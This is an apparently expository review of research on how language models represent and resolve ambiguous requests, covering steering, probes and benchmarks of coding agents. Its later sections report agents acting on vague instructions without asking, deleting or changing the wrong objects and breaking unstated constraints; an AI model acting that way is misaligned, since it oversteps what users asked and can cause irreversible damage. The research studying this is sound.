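Some models may not assign weights to candidate tasks at all. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on varying numbers of Markov chains. With few chains, the network identified which one had produced the sequence and retrieved that chain's memorised probabilities. With many, it found earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and predicted the next symbol from what had followed them. This second method needs no list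 of candidate chains, so there are no rivals to remove.

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues' function-vector experiments. As examples accumulated, the hidden states moved towards the vector of the right task. For unnatural variants of the tasks, they stayed nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception to the general pattern. The researchers also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 statements by one of three personas and fitted weights for all three. The weight of the right persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Because the fit forces the weights to sum to one, the other two necessarily fell to near zero.

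All the evidence from pretrained models is observational, and nobody can calculate the correct posterior for them. The method also depends on the data. When Yan and colleagues hid long strings of matching brackets in random text, the hidden states no longer settled into one vector per task, because the model had to track the whole history of brackets. Ordinary prompts could resemble the dice or the brackets, and Yan and colleagues leave open which natural data behave like the dice.

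### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

The Bayesian view also covers activation steering. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples as evidence for a concept and steering as a change in its prior, the probability it has before the model sees any evidence. They combine the two in one formula:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering vector, a is the effect of each unit of strength, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they provide, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

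Their main tests used personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not adopt by default, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They showed the model up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether it would make various statements. The fitting answer was "yes" for half the questions, so the model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

The researchers fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others, which is where the correlation of 0.98 comes from. They also predicted the tipping point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

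N = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

and these predictions correlated with the observed tipping points at 0.97.

With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds of the persona are 2m − 6 + √N. The tipping point, where the persona reaches even odds, is 36 examples without steering, 16 at m = 1 and 4 at m = 2. The first unit of steering replaces 20 examples and the second only 12, because early examples add more evidence than later ones. Small changes can have large effects near the tipping point. With 25 examples, increasing m from 0 to 1 raises the persona's probability from 27% to 73%.

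The formula held up to a steering strength of 3 for some personas but only 1.5 for others. At higher strengths, the vector seems to push the hidden state into regions where the pattern breaks down. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The formula's main limit here is that it cannot distinguish adding from removing. It covers only two options, the persona and everything else, and their probabilities sum to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. The steering vector is ambiguous in the same way because it is one average minus another. If the persona has direction P and the default has direction D, adding P − D both adds the persona and subtracts the default.

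With three readings, the outputs would provide slightly more evidence. Examples that removed only the country reading would leave the odds of profession against gender unchanged, whereas examples that strengthened only the profession reading would raise them. But if the country and gender readings fall equally, the outputs fit either hypothesis, as in the softmax example.

### The same share from opposite changes

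Cho and colleagues' two measures of removal, eccentricity and covariance flux, have the same problem inside the model because each is a share of the total variance. For example, if hidden states for film reviews have variances of (4, 3, 3) and the first is along the sentiment direction, that direction has a 40% share.

- Adding 20 to the first variance gives (24, 3, 3), and the share is 24/30, or 80%.
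- Cutting the other two to 0.5 gives (4, 0.5, 0.5), and the share is 4/5, or 80%.

We could tell these changes apart by the total variance, which rises from 10 to 30 in the first case and falls to 5 in the second.

Cho and colleagues justify their measures by relating variance to entropy, a standard measure of information. Their formula assumes normally distributed states, and each direction contributes half the natural logarithm of its variance plus a constant. In the example, the first change raises entropy by 0.90 and the second lowers it by 1.79. Both changes produce a share of 80%, although by the paper's own standard the first adds information and the second removes it.

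### What layer normalisation does to the rivals

In most current language models, a layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and two hidden states that differ only in length produce the same copy. If the three task components were the whole state, (5, 2, 2) and (2, 0.8, 0.8) would be such a pair, because the second is 0.4 times the first. The next layer would therefore receive the same input whether an earlier head had added 3 units of profession or removed 60% of both rivals.

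Real hidden states contain much more than three task components, so the effect is usually smaller. Suppose that the state has a length of 10, including 2 units of each task. Raising the profession from 2 to 5 increases the length to

√(100 − 4 + 25) = 11

and in the rescaled copy, the country component shrinks by 1/11, or about 9%. So does every other component except the profession. This gives researchers a way to recognise the side effect. If the country shrinks by 9% and so do components that have nothing to do with any of the tasks, addition explains the whole fall. If the country shrinks by half and the unrelated components don't, some part of the model has probably cancelled it.

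Rescaling doesn't change the length of the residual stream itself, because each layer reads a rescaled copy but adds its update to the original. Two states that match after rescaling can therefore respond differently to later context. If a later layer adds 3 units of country, (5, 2, 2) becomes (5, 5, 2), where profession and country are tied, while (2, 0.8, 0.8) becomes (2, 3.8, 0.8), where country is nearly twice as large as profession. In this example, a task signal that grew by addition is harder to overturn than one that became dominant because its rivals shrank.

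### Four tests

The two hypotheses do make different predictions about specific rivals. For the Curie prompt, with examples that call for a profession, the predictions are:

| Test | If examples only add | If examples remove rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the country component before rescaling | It stays the same | It falls by more than unrelated components do |
| Train a new probe to find the country | The probe still works | It works less well, or fails if the erasure is complete |
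| Ask for the country later, with "Marie Curie" out of reach | The model can answer | The model struggles to answer |
| Delete the rivals from a bare prompt and add nothing | The task signal is still too weak | The model names the profession |

Measuring absolute size is the simplest of these, but neither Cho and colleagues nor Kirsanov and colleagues did it. Kirsanov and colleagues measured named rivals, but only with a relative measure of how easy they were to separate.

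Their result, that rivals became harder to separate as examples accumulated, is a partial test of whether rivals stay decodable. A full test would train new probes, linear and nonlinear, on the hidden states before and after the examples. Measuring a decline in the country's presence in the model's output would not be enough. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that hidden states in Pythia-6.9B could encode whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's readout expressed it, because a probe and the readout can use different directions. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes a similar gap in factual questions, where irrelevant text before a question can weaken the model's support for an answer such as "Berlin" while the measured signal for the subject's attributes stays essentially the same.

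Restoration is hard to test because later tokens can attend to the original prompt. If a user gives ten examples of professions and then writes "now give her country", a capable model will answer, but it may do so by attending to "Marie Curie" again, even if the hidden state at the earlier colon had not kept the country. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how long models retain information about their prompts, separates what the hidden state carries from what any reader could recover from the generated text. It appends the same text to different prompts and compares the hidden states across that text. Those hidden states can still draw on the prompt through attention, so a test of removal needs a further control.

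One could run this test by taking the last token's hidden state after the profession examples, blocking that token from attending to earlier ones, and adding a task vector for the country. If the model then answered "Poland", the state must have still encoded the country. Repeating the procedure on the bare prompt would show whether the country was there before the examples were added. Cho and colleagues already block attention in this way to test their filters, but not to look for a rival interpretation. The restoration experiments on image classifiers concerned changes to a model's weights, so they don't establish what a prompt does.

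### Does a pure projection suffice?

Cho and colleagues' filter can't answer this, because it has a bias and can write along directions that it didn't read from. The closest experiment in a pretrained language model comes from Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They used 34 factual relations, such as a country's capital, and prompts with 12 examples. For each question they ran Llama-3-8B once on a clean prompt and once on a corrupted one, in which shuffled labels or a similar change had destroyed the pattern. Then they replaced part of the corrupted hidden state with the matching part of the clean one:

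new state = corrupted state + P(clean state − corrupted state)

P is the projection onto a 73-dimensional subspace of the full 4,096-dimensional space. The researchers chose this subspace because it varied most closely with the relations' answers.

| Part replaced | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
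| The whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |

Accuracy with the clean prompt was 66.0%. In a related test, the researchers inserted the state for a different relation, and the model switched to that relation 58.8% of the time. It switched only 2.3% of the time with random subspaces of the same size and 3.3% with subspaces from unrelated tasks.

These results count against the version of the removal hypothesis in which the model must discard everything outside the task's subspace, as Cho and colleagues' filter does. Most of the lost accuracy returned even though the hidden state outside the subspace's 73 dimensions still came entirely from the corrupted prompt. The experiment can't separate adding from removing inside the subspace, because it deletes the corrupted contents and inserts the clean ones in a single step.

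The subspace may also carry more information about the answer than about the task. Tang and colleagues made the swap at layer 30 of 32, and both runs contained the same question. By that layer, the clean state may already contain "Tokyo", in which case copying it would restore the right answer without specifying the task. Swaps before layer 15 had almost no effect, whereas task vectors usually work best in the middle layers.

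To test removal alone, researchers would start with a bare prompt, project out the country and gender directions, and see whether the model named the profession. They would leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged and insert nothing from another run. As a control, they would also need to project out unrelated directions of the same size. Success would show that removal is enough to specify the task, but not that ordinary examples work this way.

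### What switching off heads can show

The most direct causal evidence for removal in ordinary runs is that switching off the denoising heads lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads. But switching off heads that a model needs for every task would also lower accuracy more, so this comparison can't show that the denoising heads select the intended task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how large this problem can be, using five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they estimated which attention heads and feed-forward blocks most influenced the answer, and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. These components make up the task's circuit. They then compared how much switching off a task's own circuit reduced performance with how much switching off the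 other tasks' circuits did.

| Unit switched off | Extra damage from a task's own circuit, first method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For circuits made of whole heads and blocks, it barely mattered which task's circuit the researchers switched off. Removing most of these circuits still did more harm than removing random components of the same kind, which is the usual test of a circuit. The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. On a scale where 1 means identical, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

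This doesn't refute the evidence for denoising heads. Denoising heads are all attention heads, whereas feed-forward blocks made up much of the shared components and more than 90% of the first method's circuits in the Gemma models. Li and Subramani also note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in the hidden state. Cho and colleagues found that most denoising heads were specific to one dataset and only a few were shared across several.

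But a small overlap between sets of heads doesn't mean that each set matters only for its own task. When Li and Subramani switched off the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's, this usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Switching off its components cut accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by an average of 25%. A similar experiment for denoising heads would be to switch off the ones found with news stories and measure accuracy on film reviews.

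Even a perfectly specific head could work by adding a signal or by removing a rival one. Researchers could test which by switching off the head and measuring each component of the hidden state separately, before any rescaling. The country component should grow if the head had been removing it. If the head had instead been adding the profession, the profession component should shrink and the country component should stay the same.

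## Does the model register ambiguity, and does it say so?

If the rival readings of a prompt remain inside a model, a developer may be able to detect that a request is ambiguous before the model acts on it. The hidden state could represent each reading, such as the profession and the country in the Curie prompt, or it could contain only a signal that the request is unclear. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" names no country, and a model could register that omission without representing the president of Russia or of France.

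Linear probes for ambiguity are much better at finding a flag, meaning a separate signal that a question is ambiguous, than at finding competing readings. Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state give the strengths of two readings. Clear questions produce (4, 0) or (0, 4) equally often, and ambiguous questions produce (2, 2). Both groups then have the same average, (2, 2), so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. If a third number holds the flag, clear questions produce (4, 0, 0) or (0, 4, 0) and ambiguous ones produce (2, 2, 1). A linear probe can now separate the groups perfectly, but it does so by using the third number, so its success is not evidence about the first two.

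### Ambiguity in a single number

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained such probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using pairs of ambiguous and clear questions from two datasets. In AmbigQA, for example, the clear version of "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" specifies the NBA. In SituatedQA, the clear version adds a time or a place.

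The probes used each question's hidden states at layer 14, averaged over all its tokens. After training on 400 questions of each kind, they classified 91–97% of new questions correctly. Methods that asked the models about ambiguity or measured how uncertain their outputs were scored only 47–62%.

The researchers then looked for the individual numbers in the averaged state that the probes relied on most, which they call ambiguity-encoding neurons. Probes that used only these neurons (one in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama, out of thousands) still scored 89–97%. The same neurons came up in both datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other. On TriviaQA, a set of mostly clear quiz questions, the probes classified at least 89% of the questions as clear.

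Changing these neurons also changed the answers. When the researchers steered only the selected neurons on ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly, Llama declined to answer or asked for clarification about half the time, Mistral 18–24% of the time and Gemma 12–13%. Steering the whole hidden state raised these rates to between 54% and 93%. Steering the neurons in the opposite direction made the models answer 17–56% of the questions they had declined, while steering them in the original direction left more than 92% of those responses unchanged. The effect therefore depends on the direction of steering and isn't just a result of disrupting the model.

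But the neurons may affect the model's willingness to answer more than its recognition of ambiguity. The steering direction came from comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that a model had declined to answer, so it mixes ambiguity with refusal. When the researchers steered Gemma on a question about the current prime minister of Iraq, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, which is a reason for not answering but doesn't identify a second reading of the question.

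### A possible length detector

The probes may also have been detecting short questions. The clear versions are usually longer because they add the missing details, and averaging over tokens can make length a very strong signal.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few values in a model's hidden states can be thousands of times larger than the rest. These values appear at only a few tokens and stay nearly constant whatever the text is about. In an early release of Mistral 7B, they are in position 2070 of the hidden state, which is also the number of Mistral's ambiguity neuron.

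Suppose this position has a value of 300 at the first token and about zero at the others. The average is then 30 for a 10-token question and 20 for a 15-token question. A probe with a cutoff of 25 would classify the short question as ambiguous and the long one as clear, based only on their length.

Later work makes this more plausible. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations in the base versions of the Mistral and Gemma models that Zhang and colleagues used. Replacing these activations with their average values left the models' predictions almost unchanged, so the activations seem to carry little information about the text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when the text starts with a beginning-of-text marker, Mistral has a massive activation at the marker and no longer has one at the first punctuation mark. The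 average depends most directly on length when each question has a single large value.

Length would explain several other findings too. The probes reached nearly full accuracy before layer 5, which is consistent with Mistral's massive activations forming by layer 2. Transfer between the datasets would be easy because the clear versions add words in both. TriviaQA's questions also tend to be long, so a length detector would classify most of them as clear. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the matching position is evidence for Mistral only. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length could test it.

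*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should use a more general control, a second classifier trained on simple features of the prompt such as its length and keywords. By this standard, a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms the second classifier. Most probing studies omit this control. Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with other ways of questioning the model, but not with such a classifier.

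### Adding and subtracting ambiguity

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) used sentence pairs that differ less. It paired "John and Anna are married" once with "John and Anna are both married" and once with "John and Anna are married to each other". The 907 training pairs covered ambiguity from four sources: a word's meaning, the grammar, the scope of words such as "not", and what the speaker is trying to convey.

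They put each sentence into a prompt that asked whether the sentence was ambiguous, and recorded the model's hidden state just before the answer. For each kind of ambiguity, the direction v is the average hidden state for ambiguous sentences minus the average for clear ones.

Because the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No" at that point, v might just be a direction for "Yes". The researchers tested this by measuring how far steering moved the score

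log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A general "Yes" direction should move the score about equally for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. But in some layers, mostly in the lower middle of the models, steering moved the score more for ambiguous sentences, although the effect was reported as weak.

The researchers also looked at how steering changed a model's explanations. One question asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, with 1935, 2000, 1965 and 1975 as options. Without steering, the model chose 1935 and wrote that there was no ambiguity. When they added the vector for grammatical ambiguity, the model called the question slightly ambiguous and described a fictitious 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965 and selected by the 14th in 2011. It still chose 1935, but lowered its stated confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. When they subtracted the vector, the model chose 1935 with full confidence and wrote that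 the question was not ambiguous.

Adding the vector made the model call the question ambiguous and then invent a second reading to fit. The original question has only one sensible reading, so the vector didn't uncover a reading that the model had overlooked.

Subtracting the vector is harmless here for the same reason. On a question that really is ambiguous, it would hide the ambiguity rather than resolve it. In the toy example, let the two clear versions of "John and Anna are married" have the states (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and the ambiguous sentence the state (2, 2, 1). Averaging over both pairs gives

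v = (2, 2, 1) − (2, 2, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

Subtracting v from the ambiguous state gives (2, 2, 0). This removes the flag but leaves the two readings tied. A real vector might also favour one reading, but it would favour the same one whatever the user meant. Resolving the ambiguity requires information about the user's intention, which a fixed vector doesn't contain.

In another example, the researchers asked the model what "Maria spilled the beans" means. It normally explained that Maria had revealed a secret and also mentioned the literal meaning. After they subtracted the vector, it gave only the idiomatic meaning. The speaker probably meant that, but the model had received no new evidence for it.

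### Better confidence estimates

Nikas and colleagues mainly propose using their directions for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers, and these probabilities were usually too high.

Besides steering, they tried fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. Their method, DART, penalises any change in the hidden state outside the subspace of the four ambiguity directions:

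penalty = ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

h₀ is the original hidden state, h is the new one, and P is the projection onto the subspace. Training penalizes changes to the hidden state outside the subspace but not within it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
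|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

DART has the lowest error, but ordinary fine-tuning achieves more than 90% of the improvement. The ambiguity directions do better than random ones by 0.046, so they contribute something, though they lower F1 somewhat.

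The steering result is harder to interpret because the added vector was twice as long as the average hidden state. If the vector is at right angles to that state, the sum is √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long, and rescaling before the next layer shrinks the original state by 55%. That could make a model less confident whatever the vector represents. Nikas and colleagues caution that their results don't show they have found representations of ambiguity as such, and they did not try to separate ambiguity from general uncertainty or question difficulty.

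### Recognising ambiguity only when asked

A model might register ambiguity and still not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. They asked ten models either to answer each question or to judge whether it was ambiguous. They repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

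The table shows five of the models, all now old. The first two columns show how often each model judged a question ambiguous when asked whether it was. The last two show how often it asked for clarification on the ambiguous questions when its task was to answer them.

| Model | Judged ambiguous (ambiguous questions) | Judged ambiguous (clear questions) | Asked for clarification | Asked, with passages |
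|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The gap between the first and third columns is very large. Part of it comes from the instructions, since the researchers told the models to answer in one test and gave them a definition of ambiguity in the other. Even so, the answering test is more realistic, because users mostly ask questions to get answers.

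The models are also poor at recognizing ambiguity. GPT-4.1 identified three quarters of the ambiguous questions, but it also called half of the clear ones ambiguous. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the best of the ten models was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had written those specifically to have one reading. Some questions labeled "clear" may have readings that the annotators missed, but this probably doesn't account for all of the model's errors on them.

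The models also had trouble identifying the source of the ambiguity. Su and Cardie compared the models' explanations for correct "ambiguous" verdicts with human explanations. The models too often said that several people or things shared a name, and too rarely that the question left its scope open, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a battlefield. A model can therefore correctly call a question ambiguous while misidentifying its possible meanings.

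Retrieved passages narrowed the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it in six of the ten models Su and Cardie tested, and widened it in four, measured in percentage points. Su and Cardie nevertheless conclude that the passages widen the gap. The passages reduced clarification in eight models and made six less likely to recognise an ambiguous question when asked. The gap narrowed in most models because clarification rates were already low, while recognition rates could fall further. GPT-4o's recognition rate, for instance, fell from 80.3% to 62.4%.

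Either way, passages made the models more likely to treat a question as unambiguous. A passage about the basketball All-Star game supplies an answer to "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?", but it doesn't show that the user meant basketball.

These results also can't show whether a model registers ambiguity while answering, because asking for a judgement may itself cause the model to look for other readings. Evidence that a model registers ambiguity unprompted has to come from hidden states on ordinary questions, so the possible length effect in the AmbigQA probes matters.

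### Asking about pictures

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, tested three vision-language models with about eight billion parameters each. These models take images as well as text, so a question like "What is the man holding?" is clear if the picture shows one man and ambiguous if it shows several. On one dataset, ClearVQA, the right response to an ambiguous question was to ask for clarification. On the other, AQuA, it was to list the possible referents with an answer for each.

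Their steering vector represents a way of responding rather than ambiguity. For ambiguous questions, they took the hidden states for a response that asked for clarification or listed the possible referents, and subtracted the hidden states for a response that committed to one referent. Both responses were to the same image and question, so the ambiguity cancelled out.

On ambiguous ClearVQA questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification at a rate of 0.03 with steering alone and 0.44 with an instruction to ask if the question was ambiguous. With both, the rate was 0.92. This looks like a special interaction, but it could be simple addition on the log-odds scale that Bigelow and colleagues used for steering and examples. Going from 0.44 to 0.92 multiplies the odds of asking by about 15. The same factor would raise a rate of 0.002 to about 0.03, and without steering or the instruction the models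 almost never asked. (The comparison is approximate, since the steering was somewhat stronger in the combined condition.)

The combination also made the models ask when they shouldn't. Across the three models and both datasets, they asked or listed referents on 86.4% of ambiguous questions but also on 66.3% of clear ones. Qwen3-VL responded appropriately to 63.0% of a balanced set of ClearVQA questions with the instruction alone, but to only 51.3% with the combination, about what it would have scored by asking every time.

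The full method, AmbiSteer, adds a linear classifier that predicts from Qwen3-VL's hidden state whether the question is ambiguous. AmbiSteer adds the steering vector when the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. With this method, the models asked for clarification or listed referents on 73.6% of ambiguous questions and 17.0% of clear ones. Appropriate responses rose from 59.0% to 77.0% on average.

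This classifier provides the best evidence in these studies that a hidden state contains a signal of ambiguity, because Riedler and colleagues compared it with a classifier that saw only the words of the question:

| Dataset | Classifier on Qwen3-VL's hidden state | Classifier on the question's words |
|---|---|---|
| ClearVQA | 77.2% | 59.2% |
| AQuA | 93.8% | 83.7% |

A question's wording is a strong clue to whether it is ambiguous in AQuA but a weak one in ClearVQA, partly because ClearVQA's clear and ambiguous questions came from the same source. These questions had details removed to make them ambiguous, but a student who checked each one against its picture found that about a third were still clear. The 18-point advantage therefore probably reflects how the question relates to the picture. Classifiers built on four other image-and-text models scored no higher than 66.3%.

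The classifier was 77.2% accurate. On ClearVQA, between 72% and 96% of the inappropriate responses, depending on the model, followed a wrong prediction from the classifier. Replacing its predictions with the correct labels raised Qwen3-VL's score from 73.8% to 92.7%. On AQuA, however, most of the failures followed a correct prediction.

### From a flag to the readings

The studies of neurons, directions and pictures show, at most, that models have an internal signal that an input is ambiguous. None of them shows that the hidden state contains each possible reading. The AQuA responses come closest, because the models wrote out several readings. But a model can find one referent, write about it and then look at the picture again for the next, so the list doesn't show that all of them were present at the start. The responses also contained mistakes. When people checked 50 ambiguous questions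 per model, they found that between 9 and 16 responses listed several referents as intended but made factual errors about the picture.

A model may also leave a detail open without representing the alternatives. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small language models on recipes and children's stories after merging pairs of words. Some pairs had unrelated meanings, such as "marmalade" and "structure", which became "structalade". Others named things of the same kind, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango". In context, the models' internal representations of words like "structalade" reflected one meaning or the other, while those of words like "papango" stayed general.

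These were tiny models with artificial words, but a request with a missing detail could work like "papango". The hidden state for "the president" might represent a head of state in general, with no particular country. A flag could then mark the country as missing, but the hidden state would contain no rival countries to remove or list for the user.

To find the individual readings, researchers would need a separate probe for each. For the All-Star question, they could train one probe on clear questions about basketball and another on clear questions about baseball, then apply both to the ambiguous question before the model answers. If both readings were present, weakening the basketball component should make the model more likely to name the baseball player, Alex Bregman, instead of LeBron James. If the model only had a flag marking the question as ambiguous, there would be no basketball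 component to weaken.

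## What follows for acting safely on underspecified instructions?

Coding agents often act on unclear instructions without asking, and they then usually change the wrong thing or too much. Ji and colleagues measured this with 69 tasks in releasing software and keeping it running (DevOps), such as deleting stale branches and rolling back releases. Each instruction came in 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay on a contained system or spread to a shared one. The system and the correct action stayed the same across versions.

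The researchers tested three models, two of them small, in three harnesses (software that runs a model's commands and returns the results). The agents could act without approval, and a script compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

| Model and harness | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
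| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The abstract gives a higher overstep rate, 55.8–67.8%, but that counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

Vagueness about the target caused the most failures. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong target. Yet agents still acted in 59.5% of all runs with the vaguest references, compared with 70.9% when the target was unique. The possible damage barely affected how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0%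 on shared ones.

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it, and they recommend harnesses with such a tool. But the model overstepped equally often in both harnesses, and its safe success rate was lower in Codex (15.5%) than in OpenCode (25.3%). The extra questions seem to have replaced safe actions and silent stops more than they replaced mistakes.

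### Unclear goals and unclear limits

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. For each task, they made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or left them out. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed the constraints in the complete instructions.

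Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have performed with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with that agent's average result on the complete instructions.

| Instructions | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
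| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents in the last row broke rules that nobody had told them, so the row for ambiguous constraints is a fairer test. Those agents finished nearly as many tasks as agents with complete instructions, but they broke a constraint in more than half of the runs. Users are less likely to notice an unclear limit than an unclear goal, because an unclear goal tends to stop the work, while a task finished under an unclear limit may look fine.

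Answers to agents' questions would have helped most when the goal was missing. They would have helped little when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. How often agents asked also varied by harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses.

### Four ways to interpret "Delete the old one"

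Suppose a user tells an agent, "Delete the old one," in the style of Ji and colleagues' vaguest branch-deletion prompts. (The wording and the branches are invented.) Three branches in the project could match. *search-2024* has gone longest without a change, *checkout-v1* was replaced by *checkout-v2*, and *login-old* has "old" in its name. The user means *checkout-v1*.

Todd and colleagues, Herbster and colleagues, and the other researchers whose vectors and projections are relevant here worked with prompts and conversations, not with agents that run commands. The claims below about the branches are inferences from their results.

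The user could add examples of earlier requests in which "the old one" meant a superseded branch. These would help only if those branches were neither the longest untouched nor named "old", since otherwise the examples would also fit the rival readings. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clear examples drew attention away from ambiguous ones, which weakened the rival reading without deleting it. The other branches would still be in the prompt, so a later correction could work. Anyone could also check whether the examples had misled the agent, and how. But the examples show only what the user meant on other occasions, and if every one shows an immediate deletion, they may also teach the agent not to ask.

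A developer could add a task vector for "choose the superseded branch". This would also leave the other readings available, but the transcript wouldn't show that the developer had favoured one of them. A user who lost the wrong branch would therefore struggle to find out why. Switching the vector off afterwards wouldn't restore the branch. The vector would also affect requests that mean something else, such as "Delete the one nobody has touched since 2024."

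The model's representation of the task might not last through the task either. An agent has to list the branches, inspect them and then delete one, but in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a single vector generally induced only the first of several tasks.

Projection would work by removing readings. If "superseded", "untouched" and "named 'old'" start at (2, 2, 2), projecting out "untouched" gives (2, 0, 2). This rules out *search-2024* but leaves the other two readings tied. A second projection could break the tie if each reading has its own direction and the developer knows which to remove. If the developer removes "superseded" by mistake, the agent loses the reading the user meant and may have no internal sign that anything is missing.

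Even the right projection could remove something useful. Superseded branches have usually gone untouched for a while, so the direction for "superseded" may overlap with the direction for "not recently changed". A careful agent would also use the date of the last change to notice that a colleague was still working on *checkout-v1*.

The agent could instead ask, "Do you mean *checkout-v1* (replaced by *checkout-v2*), *search-2024* (unchanged for the longest time), or *login-old*?" This shows the user every reading and lets them catch the mistake before the agent deletes anything. It is also the only one of the four methods by which the agent learns what the user wants this time.

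Asking for confirmation takes up the user's attention. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those commands may well be fine, but someone who approves nearly everything could also approve the wrong deletion. A question that makes the user choose a branch is harder to answer without thinking than "Delete *search-2024*?"

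### Outweighing a rival or deleting it

The best argument for removing rival interpretations is that they might seem less likely to return during a long task than if they were only outweighed. An agent reads a lot of text after the original instruction, and any of it could revive an interpretation the model had set aside.

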